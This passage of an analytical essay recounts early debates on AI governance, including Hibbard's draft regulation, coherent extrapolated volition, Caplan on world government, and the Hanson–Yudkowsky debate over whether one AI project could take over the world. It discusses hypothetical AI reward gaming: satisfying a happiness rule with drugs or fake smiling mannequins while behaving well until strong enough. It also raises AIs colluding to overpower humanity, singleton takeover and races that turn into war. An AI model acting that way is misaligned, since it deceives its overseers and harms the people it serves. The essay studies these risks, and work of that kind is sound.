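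Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides' underlying disagreement was about how quickly AI would develop. Regulation and peer review have time to work if AI arrives gradually, but not if one system takes off suddenly. Yudkowsky had already partly agreed, writing that if AIs had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that explosive growth in intelligence could take years or decades more. He argued that even a fast machine would have to learn good judgement from experience.

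### Competence and consent

The exchange became more heated later in May. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and that the masses did not deserve Hibbard's faith in them. Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy." He thought democracy gives its representatives an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard accused the institute's side of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the public. Their attitude reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that such movements always bring misery when they get power.

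The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's, which was mostly about legislators who overrate themselves. Still, both answered a question about who has authority by discussing who is competent. Voters' ignorance is a good reason not to let them design an AI, but it does not entitle somebody else to build one on their behalf. A patient's ignorance of surgery likewise does not entitle the surgeon to operate without asking. In Hibbard's version of the argument, anyone who respects people enough to want a safe outcome for them should also get their consent.

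### Three policies and a draft law

Hibbard saw three choices: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or regulate it. He associated prohibition with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued for it in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Hibbard thought prohibition would fail because people would want AI's benefits and outlaws would build it anyway. He attributed support for unregulated AI to SIAI and most of SL4. He called this policy politically impossible, since frightened voters would demand action once machines began to surprise them, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He considered regulation the best of several bad choices but did not want it yet, because he thought nobody was near real intelligence and rules would only obstruct research.

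He answered the obvious objections, including the claim that rules would slow honest projects and let cheats win. He replied that cheats would have to hide their computers and experts, while a frightened government could spend on the scale of its 400-billion-dollar defence budget. He found it "disturbing" that some countries might have no rules at all, and could only hope that democracies would stay richer and learn to work together. Most of the argument rests on the probability close to 1, which he did not derive. If doing nothing is almost certain to end in disaster, nearly any alternative looks better. Brian Atkins had defended the Sysop in the same way.

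Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and said that no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard later described this challenge as a request from SIAI for a draft regulation. He replied on 29 May, admitting that he had no experience of law or politics. His rule covered any artifact that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, and he guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵. The artifact's only initial "reinforcement value", meaning what its training rewards, would have to be human happiness. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could get exemptions after inspection.

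He offered a strict and a looser way to enforce this:

- **Strict:** only a government project, on the lines of the Manhattan Project, could develop learning machines above the limit. It could run several competing designs, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee their review.
- **Looser:** the government could also license outside projects. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

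In both cases the government would monitor computer chips because, although chips are everywhere, only a few factories make them. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* might contain a mechanism that shut them down in any large cluster without an inspection certificate. Informers would help find illegal projects, and treaties would extend the system abroad, with inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

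Some of Hibbard's numbers soon became outdated. He thought chips running at 10¹² operations per second, a thousandth of *N*, would be plenty for home use and about as fast as existing technology could go. Graphics cards for video games reached that speed in 2008, though he did say that any such plan would have to adapt.

The draft met the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge, since it was specific and somebody could try to enforce it. Yudkowsky thought it failed the second half disastrously. In an objection that Hibbard quoted in full, he argued that an AI could satisfy the rule with a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins that looked and sounded happy, and that it would behave well until it was strong enough to make them. Hibbard replied that no intelligent mind would be so crude. He said the AI would learn that human happiness depends on family, food, freedom and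 friends, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing about this in June 2006, when Yudkowsky gave a clearer example, which Hibbard quoted in his answer. Suppose the AI's training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. Both "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" fit every example. Greater intelligence will help the AI distinguish a molecular smiley face from a person when it later meets one, but won't help it determine which rule its makers had in mind. Hibbard answered that people overwhelmingly agree about what counts as human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same classification. That works while people can still correct the AI, but Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once they no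 longer can.

Yudkowsky was right on this point, and it matters for regulation because a law that prescribes one value puts the same mistake into every lawful AI. By 2006 Hibbard had rejected his own 2001 proposal to fix the recognition of emotions in advance, which his draft law had come close to requiring. However, a legislature can amend a law, at least until the takeoff. The licences, inspectors and chip controls also do not depend on the happiness rule, so they could enforce a better standard if anyone found one.

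Hibbard's strict version also resembles the plan he was attacking. One well-funded project builds the first powerful AI while the law restricts everyone else, and the AIs take over enforcement after the takeoff. The difference is that an elected government is in charge instead of a private institute. That matters for Americans, but about 95% of people in 2003 lived outside the United States and had no more say in Congress than in SIAI.

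### What would humanity want?

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would base an AI's goals on everyone's values. The programmers would write as few moral rules as they could. The AI would study living people, work out what they would want if they knew more and thought better, and act where those wishes agreed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insisted that the builders must not write in ideas they thought good, such as libertarianism or socialism. If this worked, the team would not need a mandate to rule, because its opinions would count for no more than anyone else's. Rivals would also have less reason to race, since an honest competitor's AI should reach the same answer.

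Pluralists reply that somebody still has to choose the procedure, including whom to count, how far to extrapolate and how to combine wishes that conflict. Michael Wilson, an SL4 correspondent who was broadly sympathetic to CEV, conceded in November 2005 that its results would depend on its starting conditions and structure far more than Yudkowsky might like. Hibbard's own scheme gave unhappiness more weight than happiness, and he thought CEV did something similar. In an invented example, one policy makes 90 people out of 100 better off by 10 units each and the other 10 people worse off by 20, while a second policy makes all 100 better off by 5. The first policy wins on a plain average, by 7 to 5, but the second wins by 5 to 3 if losses count three times as much as gains. The weight given to losses therefore decides whether the ten people lose out, and both officials and voters can understand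 it. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that he did not expect AI to offer any such variable to vote on.

The programmers could let the AI work out which weight people would want, but it would need a starting weight to combine their answers.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that people's wishes would converge. A prediction gives a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no collective wish that holds across all of them. As he read the proposal, an AI that found no reliable answer would decline to create a superintelligence. But that would not stop anyone else from creating one. An AI that requires near-unanimity may do very little, and may not even protect people from the next superintelligence project, while one that requires less agreement overrides a minority in the name of what they would have wanted.

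Hibbard also argued on practical grounds that SIAI was unlikely to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government, and that if it did, the US government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, in Hibbard's account, faced prison if he continued the work or published it. Hibbard added that many cryptography papers followed and that the government more or less gave up. The case therefore shows that a state may try to suppress such work, but it is little evidence that the state will succeed.

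CEV also differs from democracy because the AI consults a prediction of each person, and the actual person never gets to refuse. Better mathematics would not change this. Hibbard had wanted a continuing exchange between the machine and the public, partly so that its values could change as theirs did. Yudkowsky could answer that he wanted to extrapolate because people's actual votes are often ignorant. But people would then have to trust the AI's prediction of what they would have said.

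### Separate regions under one protector

Another SL4 correspondent, Russell Wallace, objected mainly to the collective part of CEV. He accepted that an AI must interpret people's wishes intelligently, because granting them literally could be fatal. But he wanted an escape clause that would let people choose a different path if they disliked where everyone else's wishes led. His proposal, "domain protection", would divide the future into separately governed regions. By November 2005 he had begun to think it might not be so far from CEV.

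Wilson agreed that an escape clause would make the two proposals very similar, with everyone starting in the CEV region. But he argued that if the clause was a good idea, CEV ought to produce it without anyone specifying it in advance. He disliked domain protection as a foundation because it was a permanent rule that a few people would impose on the rest of history, and he doubted that anyone could think such a rule through well enough. He thought it might still form part of a hybrid.

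Wallace's proposal lets each region follow its own wishes, which deals with disagreements that CEV may be unable to resolve. But something must guard the borders, keep one region from conquering another and make sure that people can leave. If that something is an AI no region can resist, domain protection limits what a singleton does but doesn't eliminate it. The problem of the hell polis also returns, and a child born in one has not chosen it. If the AI enforces minimum rights everywhere, somebody must decide what the minimum is. Even so, a short list of rights requires much less agreement than a common future does.

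### Caplan on world government

Hibbard trusted an elected government with the decision. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University and a colleague of Hanson's, feared what would happen if all governments merged into one. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) was about human states, but it appeared in the same book as Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and cited Bostrom's paper on singletons.

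Caplan had set out the core of his argument in a 2005 Econlib post. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. Contact with freer countries demoralizes potential successors, but a regime that cuts off contact falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government has no rivals, so it can shut out dissenting ideas without that risk. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was any movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helped a regime solve the problem of succession. In the chapter he added that competing governments must treat people well to keep them and their capital from leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* later made the same point, and argued that voters' ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would be worse in a world state.

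In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume Caplan put numbers on the risk that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000:

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
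| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The genetic figures differ because he expected that parents would want many different kinds of children, while a government with full control would breed docile ones. He admitted that all this involved guesswork, but defended giving explicit numbers because others could then see what he believed and hold him to it.

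His estimates seem to conflict with his own forecast. If the risk is 25 per cent with one country and at least 0.1 per cent otherwise, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies at most about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. Yet a page or so earlier he wrote that world government seemed likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 50 per cent, the overall risk must be at least 12.5 per cent. Perhaps he had in mind a loose world government that leaves countries in existence. Unification also explains only part of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent, because the 25 per cent includes worlds that a totalitarian conqueror has unified by force.

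Caplan's figure of 25 per cent reflects how human rulers behave, so it is much too high for a benevolent AI if Yudkowsky was right that a designed mind need not share people's habit of abusing power, and if his team succeeded in building one. But Caplan's argument about succession counts against rule by an AI. He hoped that the need to find a successor would bring down a tyranny, and an AI does not grow old, so it never needs one. Its subjects also could not move to another country or point to one that was better run. Safety would depend entirely on the AI's goals, and people with ordinary human motives control the project until the AI is in charge.

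In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater one. He suggested in the chapter that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it is exactly as bad, and a single world authority carries his 25 per cent risk of it, the authority is worth having only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. If endless totalitarianism is twice as bad, the cut must be about 50 points. Brian Atkins, who saw no stable alternative to a Sysop except total death, would have accepted the authority in either case, but someone who thought a world of many powers had a good chance of surviving would have rejected it.

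## Could a small team outgrow the world? Hanson's case and Yudkowsky's reply, 2008

Caplan asked what a world authority would do with its power, while his colleague Hanson doubted that a small AI project could get such power. On 18 November 2008, during his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1 per cent. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

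### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson started from ordinary industry, where some tools help to make other tools. Sometimes this forms a loop, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. If the loop is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it can improve very fast for a while. Hanson thought that these bursts usually end quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

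Hanson then asked his readers to imagine that a firm called UberTool wanted their money. UberTool has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, selling a few minor patents but keeping everything important, until its costs are low enough for it to emerge and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to be on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He also said he would be suspicious if UberTool talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

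Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made even its own members radically more productive. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time and seen a demonstration of modern software. An effective tool, he argued, needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

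Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He took it more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, and explained Engelbart's failure in terms of *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He argued that Engelbart's tools had a *k* far below 1 because they reached so little of the work. The hard part of writing, in his view, happens in the brain, which no word processor could improve. If Engelbart expected easier cutting and pasting to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their labour went into fighting the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent.

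Yudkowsky also gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. A programmer can run one on itself. If it becomes 20 per cent faster and uses the time saved to find further savings, each round yields only a fifth as much as the one before, so the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then to 24.8, and never passes 25.

A small team also makes very little of the progress it depends on. If it makes 1 per cent of that progress and becomes 50 per cent better at making it, its overall progress rises by half of 1 per cent, and corporations and universities routinely waste far more than that. So Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool. He and Hanson gave similar explanations, that most of what the team needed came from outside, but they disagreed about whether an AI would be in the same position. Yudkowsky thought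 it would not, because a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the intellectual work outsiders had been doing.

### Doing without everybody else

On 27 November Hanson posted parts of "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky is economic self-sufficiency. Hanson thought futurists expected far too much of it because people evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Futurists imagined space colonies that supplied all their own materials and energy, although such a colony would be easier to build in Antarctica and hardly anyone wants to build one there. They also imagined factories that did everything in a single box, including quality control and waste disposal.

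Hanson saw the idea of a small group taking over the world with one technology as another dream of this kind. For it to come true, progress in the group's field must depend only on advances that the group can keep producing itself, and must be enough to overpower everybody else. In the actual economy, advances in each place depend on advances everywhere else. He granted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and the groups that trade stay far ahead.

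Yudkowsky treated this as a question about supply chains. Engelbart had to buy his chips and electricity, and he could improve neither. A factory that built things atom by atom could take raw materials from its surroundings and make its own solar cells, so every improvement it made would feed back into itself. But Yudkowsky did not expect such a factory to appear all at once. A machine might make 25 per cent of its own parts, then 50, then 99, and still need one expensive chip from somebody else. If 25 countries were racing and sharing some of their results, they might all arrive at about the same time. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop without giving anyone a sudden advantage, partly for these reasons but mainly because designing and debugging the products would still take an enormous amount of work.

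Hanson answered that even highly automated factories might go on specializing and sending one another parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to specialized machines far away, though he admitted that this proved nothing. (People have since moved much of their heavy computing to distant data centres, which rather favours Hanson.)

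Hanson's conditions concern other people's advances more than their supplies. An AI project can buy electricity from a company whose engineering never improves, as long as it can keep buying more. Needing somebody else's next invention would hold the project back. A project whose AI can do research in many fields needs fewer such inventions than Engelbart did, so Hanson's argument weakens as the AI becomes more general. He could still reply that a team would need other people for a long time before its AI became that general.

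### What widens or narrows a lead

UberTool and Engelbart are single cases. Hanson also asked the general question of how far the best competitor is likely to get ahead of the others when several firms are developing the same kind of product. His final list had 15 factors. These seven bear most directly on AI:

| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Widens it | Each win brings resources that help with the next one |
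| Grabbing first | Widens it | Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than the resource is worth |
| Lumpy design | Widens it | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, and one team may get them right |
| Information leaks | Narrow it | Rivals copy the best design |
| Shared standards | Narrow it | Rivals can understand and use whatever leaks |
| Interdependence | Narrows it | The winner needs inputs from other firms, which gain too |
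| More competitors | Narrow the lead over second place, but widen the lead over the average | More attempts produce more good results near the top |

The last row holds when results cluster, as people's heights do. If a few results are vastly better than the rest, adding competitors may not bring the top two closer together.

Hanson applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. The first farmers and the first industrialists also did well, but far less so. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks, since other people could see and copy what farmers and factory owners were doing. He thought this boded well for the future.

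Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's original list and suggested several more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson worked many of the suggestions into his list, but was not sure he understood recursivity and saw no reason why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

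About two weeks later, Yudkowsky sorted technologies by how steep their progress is. With some, progress is so gradual that nobody wins outright even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, a secretive leader can pull away, but sharing keeps the field together. He thought nanotechnology was probably like that. He expected AI to have "upward cliffs", where one participant makes a discovery and can then take over no matter how much the others have shared. He most needed to establish that these cliffs exist, because sharing works well against small leads but not against a single discovery that makes its owner unbeatable before anyone can copy it.

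### Why chimpanzees did not keep up

Yudkowsky did have a precedent for a sudden jump in ability. In his post "Surprised by Brains", he imagined two observers arguing about the first hominids. The believer thinks that creatures with language may design complicated machines within centuries, far faster than natural selection could. The sceptic finds this absurd, arguing that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominids' genes and so should be 95 per cent as good at exchanging ideas. He also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth. The sceptic's objections sound sensible, but he turns out to be wrong.

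Hanson again answered that the advantage from an innovation depends on how easily it leaks to others. A gene for a better brain could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so it spread only as humans spread. But people could copy one another's ideas, so whoever had an idea first gained much less from it. He asked what would stop innovations from spreading among AIs as ideas do among people.

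Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because the important innovations would be changes to the way a mind works, and a person cannot install an improved visual cortex. He also expected AIs of different designs to have trouble learning from one another, since AI projects had much less in common than nanotechnology projects and shared very little of what their systems knew. Even if the AIs traded, he argued, they would leave people out. Many AIs could advance in step, compromise with one another and "eat the biosphere".

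That last possibility is bad for both people and the protective plan. Humans left chimpanzees behind as a whole population, and no single tribe took everything. The precedent therefore supports Yudkowsky's fear that AIs in general could outrun humanity. It gives much less support to the idea that one AI could outrun all the others, as a small team's AI would have to do to protect the world from everyone else's.

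Any two competent minds, even with different designs, can exchange a proof, a chip layout or the recipe for a drug, but they can less easily exchange a skill that one of them stores in a form specific to its design. How far a leader can get ahead therefore depends on how much of its ability consists of such skills and how quickly rivals can learn them for themselves.

### Architecture and content

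Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about lumpy design, or whether a mind depends more on its architecture (its few basic design choices) or its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates). Yudkowsky leaned towards architecture, in which case a small team that made the right choices might suddenly have a powerful AI. Hanson leaned towards content, in which case the team would have an enormous amount to gather, and many other people would be gathering it too.

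They disagreed in this way about Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote before and during the early 1980s. Eurisko solved problems by following rules of thumb, and it could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and changed it to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human opponent before. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But Eurisko eventually ran out of useful changes to make, even though Lenat was helping it to prune its rules.

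Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko lacked insight, meaning abstract understanding that makes a whole range of problems easier, as Newton's calculus did. Lenat came to think that such programs knew too little, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible, complained that Yudkowsky had not said what was wrong with it, and titled a later post "I Heart Cyc". Eurisko had little insight and little knowledge, and either shortage could have stopped it, so its case does not show which explanation is right.

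Hanson accepted that big insights exist, but he guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many that help with narrow problems and a few that help with very broad ones. So it matters how many of the broad ones a team needs and how long it can keep them to itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 insights remain and each doubles an AI's ability. A project that had all 20 while its rivals had none would be about a million (2²⁰) times as able as they were. But if rivals learned of each insight soon enough to stay within two of the leader, the leader would be at most four times as able. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor who mostly took Yudkowsky's side, said that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Such a delay matters only if the next insights arrive before it ends.

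Hanson continued to use the contrast in a research proposal to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. He distinguished three sources of AI: copying human brains, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in "mind design architecture". He proposed to spend three years analysing a multipolar future.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's main reply was that people had improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years with much the same brains, whereas an AI that could rewrite itself would also improve the intelligence doing the work. He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at a constant speed, a graph of its distance over time is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is exponential. He called this folding the graph in on itself. He expected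 a self-improving AI's curve to be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was above some threshold.

A simple model of a project's growth is d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵃ, where *y* is the project's ability, starting at 1, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. The values of *a* and the units of time are invented for illustration.

| *a* | *y* at *t* = 0.9 | Time taken by the first doubling | Time taken by the second doubling |
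|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With *a* below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *a* equal to 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With *a* equal to 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and *y* becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In practice, growth would accelerate until it met some limit that the equation leaves out, such as heat or a shortage of materials. Early measurements would not reveal which case applied, because at *t* = 0.1 the three values of *y* are 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11.

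Yudkowsky's folding can turn exponential growth into growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose engineers outside the computer improve chip quality, *y*, at a rate that rises exponentially with time, so that d*y*/d*t* = e*ᵗ*. If *y* starts at 0, it reaches about 1.5 at *t* = 0.9 and keeps growing exponentially. Now suppose the engineers are programs running on the chips. Their speed depends on chip quality rather than on time, so e*ᵗ* becomes e*ʸ*. With d*y*/d*t* = e*ʸ*, *y* is about 2.3 at *t* = 0.9 and becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

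Shulman worked out a version for "ems", Hanson's name for whole brain emulations, working software copies of human brains. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving em design, *h* the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*). Each researcher adds one researcher-year per year, and what they learn lets the same hardware run more of them. Shulman argued that steady doubling would require *e* to depend on *s* in one specific way, which would be different for each amount of hardware. If that relationship stayed the same but the project had much less hardware, improvement would slow to a crawl, and with ten times as much it would explode.

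His equation does not quite support this. If *h* is fixed, ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, but it cannot turn growth that slows down into growth that speeds up. If *e* is proportional to *s*, for instance, growth is exponential with any amount of hardware, and only the doubling time changes. Hardware affects the shape of the curve if the project's gains also pay for more of it, as Shulman expected they would. Suppose better software alone gives an *a* of 0.6, and the amount of hardware the project can afford also grows as *y* to the power 0.6. The exponents add up to 1.2, so the two processes together would produce explosive growth, though neither would alone.

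Hanson replied that such feedback was nothing new. Each time people learn to change something they previously had to take as given, they can use it to improve everything else, and he asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's design. Despite all that feedback, the economy's growth rate had changed very rarely. He expected em projects to make several large efficiency gains easily and then to find further gains much harder, because people take the easy ones first. Growth would then settle at a new, faster rate. He also told Yudkowsky about an economic literature on where innovations come from, including Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper on how new ideas arise from combinations of old ones. Yudkowsky, who had said that economists did not study this, withdrew the claim and started reading the literature.

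The historical record is good evidence that diminishing returns can restrain strong feedback, but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it is weaker evidence about a case in which the researchers themselves improve. He thought it absurd to project Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip, into a time when engineers think a million times faster, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if progress did not then speed up. But faster engineers, like extra hardware in Shulman's equation, make everything happen sooner without making growth explosive. Yudkowsky's most persuasive example therefore supports the new, faster growth that Hanson expected at least as well as it supports FOOM.

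### Could the leader keep the gains?

An explosion helps a small team only if the team can keep it private. Yudkowsky imagined countries racing to produce working ems in a world that already has very powerful computers, with one country a day ahead. Its ems run 10,000 times as fast as a human brain, so they get more than a year of working time in an hour. They use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, which gives them more than ten years in the next hour. By the evening, their rivals have no hope of catching up. Yudkowsky did not expect events to go like this, and he added that the lead would vanish if ems arrived before the fast computers, because the first ems would then be slow.

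Hanson expected ems to reach the market much more gradually. He thought dozens of groups would try to make them once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not see how the first to succeed would be much more than a year ahead of the others. Its first ems might be too expensive to use, and it would then have to make them cheaper through many small savings, win regulators' approval and find customers while its methods leaked out.

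Shulman answered that the leader could put its ems to work on making cheaper ems and sell nothing that gave the design away. Hanson thought this mistook the costs, because an owner who uses an em gives up the rent it could have earned, and other firms could pay that rent and do the same research. James Miller, an economist and the debate's other guest contributor, added that a firm with an inferior design could still raise money if investors expected it to do well eventually. Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its ems at wholesale prices while everybody else pays retail.

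Hanson is right if ems are for hire. If the leader refuses to hire them out, its rivals cannot rent any at any price or quickly buy the design they lack. Hanson thought the leader would find the revenue from selling irresistible, even at the risk of leaks. An ordinary company would probably agree with him, but a government, or a company that thought it could win everything by waiting, might not. Hanson saw the danger in that way of thinking and called a race between people who think this way a "total tech war".

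### Past jumps in growth, and the next one

Hanson expected one of the largest changes in history. He saw the past as long periods of steady growth with rare and sudden shifts to a faster rate. By his count there had been perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From this pattern he predicted that the next shift would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to every month. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would break. In an October comment on Econlib (2011), he still expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century.

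Yudkowsky distrusted the pattern because it didn't include a causal explanation. He did not see why the next big invention should produce roughly the same doubling time whether it was a superintelligent AI or a series of pills that each added five points to people's IQ. He preferred to explain history by changes in whatever does the designing, such as the arrival of natural selection, sex, human brains or science.

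Hanson tried to test this by checking whether those changes coincided with the biggest increases in growth, as they should have if Yudkowsky was right. He looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two of them fitted. In human history, he thought writing was more likely a result of farming than a cause, because it arrived at about the same time but did little to help farmers. He did not think scientific thinking had caused the growth of industry, since it had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

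Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into a rough sketch, and that he had not meant that faster design must immediately produce more people or more output. If a new breed of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy, the same land may support fewer wolves. The example is sound, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory with very little that anyone could check against history. Hanson raised this objection and wrote that he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect the theory to. Hanson's own series, however, had only four entries, and he could not say with much confidence what had caused any of them.

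Even so, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risks would be almost without precedent. They also agreed that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson accepted that the first groups to succeed might become enormously rich, and that a leading country might even dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he doubted that a single project could keep the whole jump in growth to itself.

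Hanson's own growth forecast makes that doubt harder to defend. If an economy doubles every 15 years, a year's head start puts a project about 5 per cent ahead. If a project doubles every month, a year's head start makes it 2¹², or 4,096, times as large as its nearest rival. A lead that Hanson thought small could then be decisive. He could reply that monthly doubling applies to the whole world economy, and that no project could grow at that rate while cut off from its suppliers, its customers and other people's inventions. His case against the small team therefore depends on the argument in "Dreams of Autarky", and the faster the growth he predicted, the more it depends on that argument.

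## Is a plan to take over the world an act of war?

Hanson expected the plan to fail but thought it could still cause harm. People who thought it might succeed could fight to stop it, and the fight would do the same damage even if they were wrong. He made this argument in "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, two days after his post on autarky.

Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a leading em project in private hands. He argued that a state with a lead could fill its em population with nationalists or ideologues who watched one another, and then use it to disarm the world's dictatorships. He also objected to Hanson's peaceful scenario, in which biological humans keep their wealth in a world of ems. That would be possible only if people could control ems very well, and somebody with that much control could also use ems to create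 a singleton by force.

### How a race becomes a war

Hanson began by noting that every new technology helps some people more than others and leaves a few worse off, so anyone can describe it as a contest. A contest looks like total war to people who believe that the other side wants complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They stop cooperating with the enemy and tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, because everything has to go into growth and fighting. They may not fight for years if the best strategy is to grow quietly and convert the gains into weapons at the end.

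According to Hanson, a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does. If the directors of one laboratory think a rival means to crush them, they will hide their results and race. The rival's directors will then see the secrecy and racing, and conclude that the first laboratory means to crush them.

A bigger technology makes this more likely because its outcome is more uncertain, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Brain emulation was the largest disruption that Hanson thought more likely than not, and he admitted it could go badly. Like Yudkowsky, he thought much depended on whether cheap, powerful computers arrived before the first emulations. If they did, the group that made the last breakthrough in modelling could suddenly become enormously rich. If that group thought it was at war, it might spend its wealth on an overwhelming military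 advantage.

Hanson saw nothing in the technology that required this. Most conflicts in modern societies take place under peace and property rights, where winners seldom hurt others much by spending their gains. He wanted em firms to seek profits and depend on one another, expecting other firms to do the same. He also thought governments overrate the advantage of being first, and pointed to the many wasteful projects they had set up to win technological races.

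Hanson therefore asked people to be careful about how they discussed such races. He wanted them to watch for evidence that powerful groups would treat a technology as war, but not to take mere discussion of the possibility as strong evidence, or to talk in ways that would alarm a reasonable listener. This advice is difficult for anyone who thinks the danger is real, because they have to describe the race to warn people about it. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson considered some statements "true but forbidden to speak". Hanson said he was not suggesting forbidding anything.

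### Yudkowsky's three kinds of technology

Yudkowsky said he would never have used a phrase as combative as "total tech war" and challenged Hanson to find anything so inflammatory in his writings. His own term was "winner-take-all". Hanson saw little difference between the two terms if everything was at stake, because the losers would hardly care whether the winner shot them or starved them.

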